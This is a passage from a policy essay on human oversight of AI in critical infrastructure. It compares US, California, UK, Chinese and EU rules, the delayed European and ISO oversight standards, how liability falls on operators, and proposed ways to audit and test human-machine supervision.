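The United States has no equivalent of Article 14. Binding rules come mainly from sector regulators, such as those for grids, pipelines and reactors. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ensure suitable human oversight of "high-impact" AI. That category includes safety-critical functions in power grids, dams and traffic control, but the memorandum covers only AI that federal agencies use. A Montana law passed the same year requires a risk-management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure, but it lets the company choose the level of supervision.

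California came closer to setting a standard, but CalMatters' *SB 833* page shows that the bill's demands weakened. The first version stated an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. The next required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve every action beforehand, except where the pause would destabilise an existing automated system critical to state infrastructure. The last version let an agency switch to periodic reviews if its own oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive" to the AI's operation. Almost any approval step disrupts software designed to act within seconds, so this exception could have covered the cases where prior approval mattered most.

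The bill applied only to state agencies, so it would not have covered private electricity companies. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, argued that there was "no standardized approach to human oversight of AI systems in critical infrastructure", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). The committee's analysis also reports that industry groups had objected mainly to a section on reporting incidents, which McNerney agreed to remove. The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0. LegiScan's *CA SB833* shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August 2026. The bill died when the two-year session ended.

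Britain has mostly left AI to its existing regulators, an approach the government set out in a 2023 white paper. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer that is prosecuted has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A grid company would have to justify either letting software act alone or relying on an exhausted operator. The duty is flexible enough to cover AI without amendment, but a company may not learn whether its supervision was adequate until after an accident.

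China has no single AI statute either. Its 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, which cover networks and systems in sectors such as energy, transport and water, give the head of the organisation overall responsibility for their security. China has been more exact than the EU on driverless taxis. Trial guidelines that its transport ministry issued in December 2023 allow remote safety staff to replace a person in the car in approved areas. There must be at least one remote staff member for every three cars, the ratio that California dropped. A fixed ratio makes compliance easy to check, even if no single ratio suits both normal operation and a power cut.

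### Who takes the blame

Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to particular people, so an investigator can identify them after an accident. The Act's own penalties apply to "operators", meaning providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain, and not to the employee on duty in the control room. A large company that neglects its duties under Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

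The Act does not protect the employee from other laws. After the fatal crash of the Uber test car in 2018, Arizona prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US accident investigators had criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works well.

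Courts can also punish a person for overriding a machine. In February 2016 a signaller at Bad Aibling in Germany, distracted by a phone game, used a special signal to send a train past the normal protection and into the path of another. Twelve people died, and a court sentenced the signaller to three and a half years in prison. A supervisor who knows of both cases might hesitate to intervene but also worry about failing to.

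But the person nearest the controls does not always take the blame. After the Überlingen collision, a court convicted managers. The "moral crumple zone" is therefore a real danger for named supervisors, but not an inevitable one.

Compensation works differently from punishment. Employers usually have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software will be able to claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The manufacturer will owe them the same amount even if an operator also failed to catch the error. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

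Britain has gone further for one kind of supervisor, the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car, by deciding in advance when they become responsible. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, protects them from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. The protection ends if the car signals them to take over, with enough time to do so, and they don't respond.

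Control-room operators in the EU have no comparable immunity, but Article 26 may help those who face blame. If a company gave an operator 600 pumping stations to watch and no training for a regional storm, the operator's lawyer could argue that the company had failed to provide the training and support the law required, and that no operator could have answered the alarms in time.

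## Why there is no accepted standard

That lawyer could not cite a standard for how many pumping stations one operator can watch, and the company could not show that it had met one. The closest documents to such a standard are a European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, and an international draft, ISO/IEC 42105. Apparently neither had been finished by early December 2026, and neither seems to set a level of supervision for a given risk.

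### The European draft

The European Commission starts the process by requesting a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the text through their joint AI committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies then comment and vote on the draft in a stage called the enquiry. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law, unless they can prove otherwise. A cited standard on human oversight would settle much of what "effectively" means in Article 14.

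DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of the oversight draft, though its text is in English. DIN published it on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC had apparently not announced the result of the enquiry by early December.

DIN publishes the draft's table of contents. The part on risk management begins with identifying risk scenarios, then has clauses on the reaction timeframe, on selecting and documenting measures, on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on "overload and conflict". Article 14 mentions neither infeasible intervention nor overload, although infrastructure companies face both. An electrical fault can do its damage in 100 milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene, and a storm that hits 600 pumping stations at once can overload the people supervising them.

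The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Going by the names, Utah's monthly sampling of prescriptions would be retrospective review, responding to an alarm would be alert-triggered intervention, and watching the software throughout a shift would be continuous monitoring. Requiring an operator to press a button before every switching action doesn't fit neatly under any of these names, even though AESIA usually recommends that kind of arrangement for high-risk systems.

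Later clauses cover what a supervisor must be able to do: disregard, override or reverse an output, and move the system to a safe state. Two clauses address automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. Article 14 requires only awareness, so a required test would go beyond it. Both clauses start on page 21, as does the next one, on interpreting outputs, so there is little room for a detailed test procedure.

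The draft's only table matches its clauses to the AI Act, so no table assigns a kind of supervision to a class of risk. The clause on selecting measures suggests that an organisation chooses its own. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the same draft, gives a scope that is "not specific to any particular sector". A document that covers both exam marking and grid switching could hardly require a human in the loop for a particular switching operation.

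According to that scope, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, usually providers. It has clauses on measures that deployers carry out, but a deployer such as a grid company, which decides how many operators work the night shift, is not its main audience.

### The international guidance

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 42105. It extends TS 8200, the specification on controllability, and applies to every type of organisation throughout an AI system's life. The ballot opened on 24 November 2025. According to DIN's page on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the German comment period ends on 16 February 2026. ISO and IEC had apparently not published a final version by early December.

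Guidance of this kind is voluntary. An auditor cannot fail a grid company for departing from it, and even if the guidance specified a level of supervision, companies would not have to follow it. It could still influence what courts and regulators regard as good practice, particularly if nothing else exists.

Europe and the international bodies are working separately by choice. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on trustworthiness and risk management jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. The Commission likewise asked for a new standard on quality management because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the AI Act. This makes sense legally, since a standard that doesn't match the Act cannot support a presumption that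 a company complies with it. But a company that sells software in Europe and Asia may end up with two standards on the same subject that use different terms.

### Why the European draft is late

CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* gives August 2025 as the original target for the key standards. In May 2025, Hallensleben (2025), the chair of JTC 21, expected most drafts to go out for comment from the third quarter of that year and the content to be mature by early 2026. The human oversight draft went out for comment about a year after that third quarter.

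The Commission had asked JTC 21 for standards in ten areas, from data quality to cybersecurity. Hallensleben counted about 200 experts on the committee, from some 25 countries, and more than 1,000 others at national level. The JRC, the Commission's research service, had warned in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time because so many groups have to agree.

Human oversight also moved from one document to another. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) shows that in February a single draft still covered human oversight, logging and transparency. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), a page from the Serbian standards body, shows a separate project in March that covered transparency and human oversight. By August the draft covered only human oversight.

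By then CEN and CENELEC had adopted emergency measures to have the standards by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote that normally follows. If a draft skips the vote, JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version, so a grid company that pointed out in September that a clause made no sense for a cascading failure might have to wait until the second edition for a correction.

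The draft standard on quality management failed to win enough support in an enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026, and it drew 1,288 comments. A later version passed the formal vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). On 19 October the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal, making it the first harmonised standard under the Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). If the oversight draft also failed its enquiry and took as long afterwards, it would be ready around the end of June 2027, leaving providers about five months to apply it before the postponed obligations begin in December.

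These delays explain why Europe has no harmonised standard on oversight yet, but not why no other body has produced an accepted one in the decades since computers began closing flood gates and opening breakers. A finished European standard would not end the disagreement either if it leaves the choice of measures to each organisation.

### Testing the explanations

Incompatible vocabularies are the most visible obstacle, and standards bodies are still adding to them. ISO/IEC TS 8200 has its own "controllability levels". ISO/IEC 42105 uses "human oversight" for both control and monitoring, whereas Manheim and Homewood want to keep control and oversight separate. ISO/IEC (2024) proposed more terms for "human-machine teaming", and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* is an early project on how organisations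 should arrange it.

A shared glossary would prevent some dangerous misunderstandings, such as the one over "Level 2", but it would not produce agreement on how much supervision is enough. Differences in vocabulary hide that disagreement more than they cause it. The two published mappings would still conflict over a cascading grid failure whatever terms they used, and TenneT and RTE don't differ over the meaning of a term either.

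Time to harm varies from milliseconds to days, so no single mode of supervision can suit all infrastructure. But a standard could take time into account, as Britain's nuclear regulator already does when it decides which faults need automatic protection. Differences in time also can't explain why organisations with similar deadlines disagree, such as those that run the London and Rotterdam flood barriers.

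A harmonised standard also has to reflect the AI Act's requirement for "commensurate" oversight. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, explains that the required level depends on risk, autonomy and context. A standard that always required approval would contradict the law.

Still, regulation can combine proportionality with numerical limits. British employers must reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and the Health and Safety Executive has published limits to go with that duty. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above one in 10,000 for the public. Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a biometric match. The EU's legislators could have set a minimum for power grids but decided not to. Proportionality therefore explains the form of the law better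 than it explains the lack of a standard.

Rapid progress in AI makes any fixed answer harder to defend. JTC 21 was set up in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A single software update can make an approval step no longer worthwhile, as in the earlier expected-loss example. Standards bodies know they are slow, and on 6 November 2026 CEN-CENELEC announced the European Agile Specification, a new type of document intended to reach the market faster.

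Rapid progress in AI makes it harder to write a lasting standard, but it cannot explain why nobody agreed on one for older systems. Much of the disagreement concerns technology that hardly changes. RTE's zone controllers use conventional optimisation, and computers have closed the Maeslant Barrier's gates since the 1990s. If AI stopped improving, grid companies would still disagree about whether software should open a breaker by itself.

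Cost and liability give companies reasons to resist a strict standard. Requiring a second operator on every shift would cost a small utility proportionally far more than a large one. Because a cited standard shifts the burden of proof, its wording could also decide who wins a court case after an accident. McClune argues that oversight should cost a little up front and save a great deal afterwards, but a company that pays for the operators and not for its customers' blackouts may not see those savings, even if society does.

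It is difficult to establish how much these interests have shaped the drafts. ETUC notes that confidentiality rules apply to all ongoing standards projects, so outsiders cannot see who asked for which change. The 1,288 comments on quality management show disagreement, but not that it was about money. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November for more openness in how the standards are developed. For now, the best evidence that cost matters comes from elsewhere, such as California's decision to drop its minimum ratio of remote staff to driverless cars, but it is only suggestive.

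The main reason there is no accepted standard seems to be the lack of an agreed measure of effective oversight. The European Files, a policy magazine, acknowledged in an article on JTC 21's work that requirements for subjects such as trustworthiness are hard to define because the subjects lack maturity or scientific consensus. A safety engineer can use failure rates per demand to compare a shutdown valve with an operator's response to an alarm, as long as the alarm is clear and the operator has practised a set response. No comparable figure exists for an operator who has to judge whether an AI's switching plan is good. If one company reported how fast its operators take over after a failure and another reported how many bad proposals its operators catch, nobody could tell from those figures which company supervises better.

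### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (April 2025), by two researchers and an official at Germany's information security agency, examines the choice this leaves auditors.

A checklist turns the law into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the supervisor has been told about automation bias, whether the supervisor has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. The audit is quick, and a small company can afford it. But the list has no clear end, since an auditor might also ask about particular skills or the maximum length of a shift. It is also unclear how often to repeat the audit. The main danger is that when a company passes, everyone assumes that the supervision works.

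In an experiment, supervisors would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode only the decisions that were wrong. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining the software's proposals. Such an experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs specialists in psychology and research methods, and probably several studies before anyone can rely on the result. A finding from one control room may not hold in another, and nobody has settled whether a company must repeat the experiment after each software update or change of staff.

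According to the paper, some requirements have no "ground truth" to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at the same time. Infrastructure is easier to test because a power line either overloads or does not. But if an operator switches power away from a line, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A simulator can rerun the same conditions without that action, which is one reason to test operators in a simulator even though it is artificial.

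One proposal is to combine the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That rule would miss the most important cases, because a company can get a clear checklist result even when its operators miss most of the software's errors. It would be better to require an experiment wherever a missed error could cause serious harm, whatever the checklist shows.

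According to the paper, without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it had done as the best option available. After a blackout, investigators would hear an equally reasonable explanation whether or not the company had required a person to approve the AI's actions.

### Four remedies and their main objections

**Fixed levels by risk class** would require the same human supervision at companies with the same risk. Canada's federal government already sets levels this way for decisions about people's rights and benefits. An inspector can check compliance in a morning. Fixed levels also protect careful companies, because if every grid company must pay for an operator to approve switching, none can undercut the others by letting the software act alone.

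A risk class describes how much harm an error could do, but not whether a person could prevent it. A rule that required approval for every high-risk action would therefore require it even in a cascade that lasts 20 seconds. Regulators could improve the rule by requiring approval when at least 30 minutes remain to act, and automatic action with a later audit when less time remains. If an overload were predicted for 2:40, the response would need an operator's approval at 2:00 but not at 2:15. However, if an update to the AI made the operator's approval do more harm than good, the rule would still apply until someone amended it.

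**A standard process for choosing** avoids that problem because the company repeats the process whenever the software changes. Every company would identify its risk scenarios, estimate the reaction time, select a form of supervision and record its reasons. The headings of prEN 18229-3 suggest a document of roughly this kind. The safety cases of driverless metros show that such a process can effectively constrain companies. A company that had to write down how many simultaneous requests its operators could handle might realize in advance that a storm could bring more than that.

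Two companies can carefully follow the same process and still choose different levels of human supervision, because each makes its own estimates and decides for itself what risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 already has this weakness. A company can also decide first and write the reasons afterwards. Regulators could make that harder by requiring each company to state in advance what evidence would change its decision, such as a catch rate below 50 percent in tests. Outsiders could then at least hold the company to its own reasoning.

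Sector-by-sector rules have the best record. Pilots, for example, have an agreed rule for when a collision warning conflicts with a controller's instructions, but no comparable rule covers all infrastructure. Companies within a sector tend to share equipment, accident reports and a regulator who understands both. They also have more similar amounts of time to act, so a rule for power grids would not also have to work for river floods. The EU has left room for this approach by pursuing the AI Act's aims for aircraft, trains and cars through those sectors' own safety laws.

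But sectors often agree on a rule only after people die. Aviation adopted its clear rule only after the Überlingen deaths, although an earlier near miss had exposed the same problem. Practice can also differ within a sector, as it does among the grid companies and flood barriers. Separate rules for each sector may also fail to cover problems that spread from one to another. For example, a rule for driverless cars could easily leave out a power cut like San Francisco's if its writers didn't consider the grid.

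**Performance tests of the human-machine team** would directly measure how well operators and software work together. A regulator would give every grid company the same simulated afternoons, including some on which the software was wrong, and count the blackouts, needless switches and late decisions. The same test would apply whether a company called its arrangement "in the loop" or "Level 2". A company whose software acted alone could show that it did better without an approval step, while one that required approval would have to show that its operators caught errors. Green wants evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it, and these tests would provide much of it.

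Such tests need many trials. If the pass mark is a catch rate of 80 percent, shown with 95 percent confidence, an operator who catches 14 out of 14 planted errors passes, because someone with a true rate of 80 percent would do that less than one time in 20. But a good operator who catches 90 percent of errors would catch all 14 only about 23 percent of the time, so a test this short would fail most good operators. Giving that operator about four chances in five of passing takes roughly 80 planted errors. At half an hour each, they would fill a 40-hour working week, and the test would also need correct proposals to measure how often operators wrongly veto them.

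The regulator could instead test the company's operators as a group. With 20 operators, each would face four planted errors in two hours, which is practical even several times a year. But the average could hide one operator who catches almost nothing, and if operators tend to miss the same errors, the 80 results would be less informative than they look. A vendor might also train its software on the regulator's scenarios, so the regulator would have to keep writing new ones.

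Suppose both grid companies took this test, one with an operator approving every switching action and the other with software that acts while an operator watches. The company that required approval might disconnect fewer healthy lines, while the other might prevent more blackouts. To rank them, the regulator would have to decide how many needless disconnections are acceptable to prevent one blackout.
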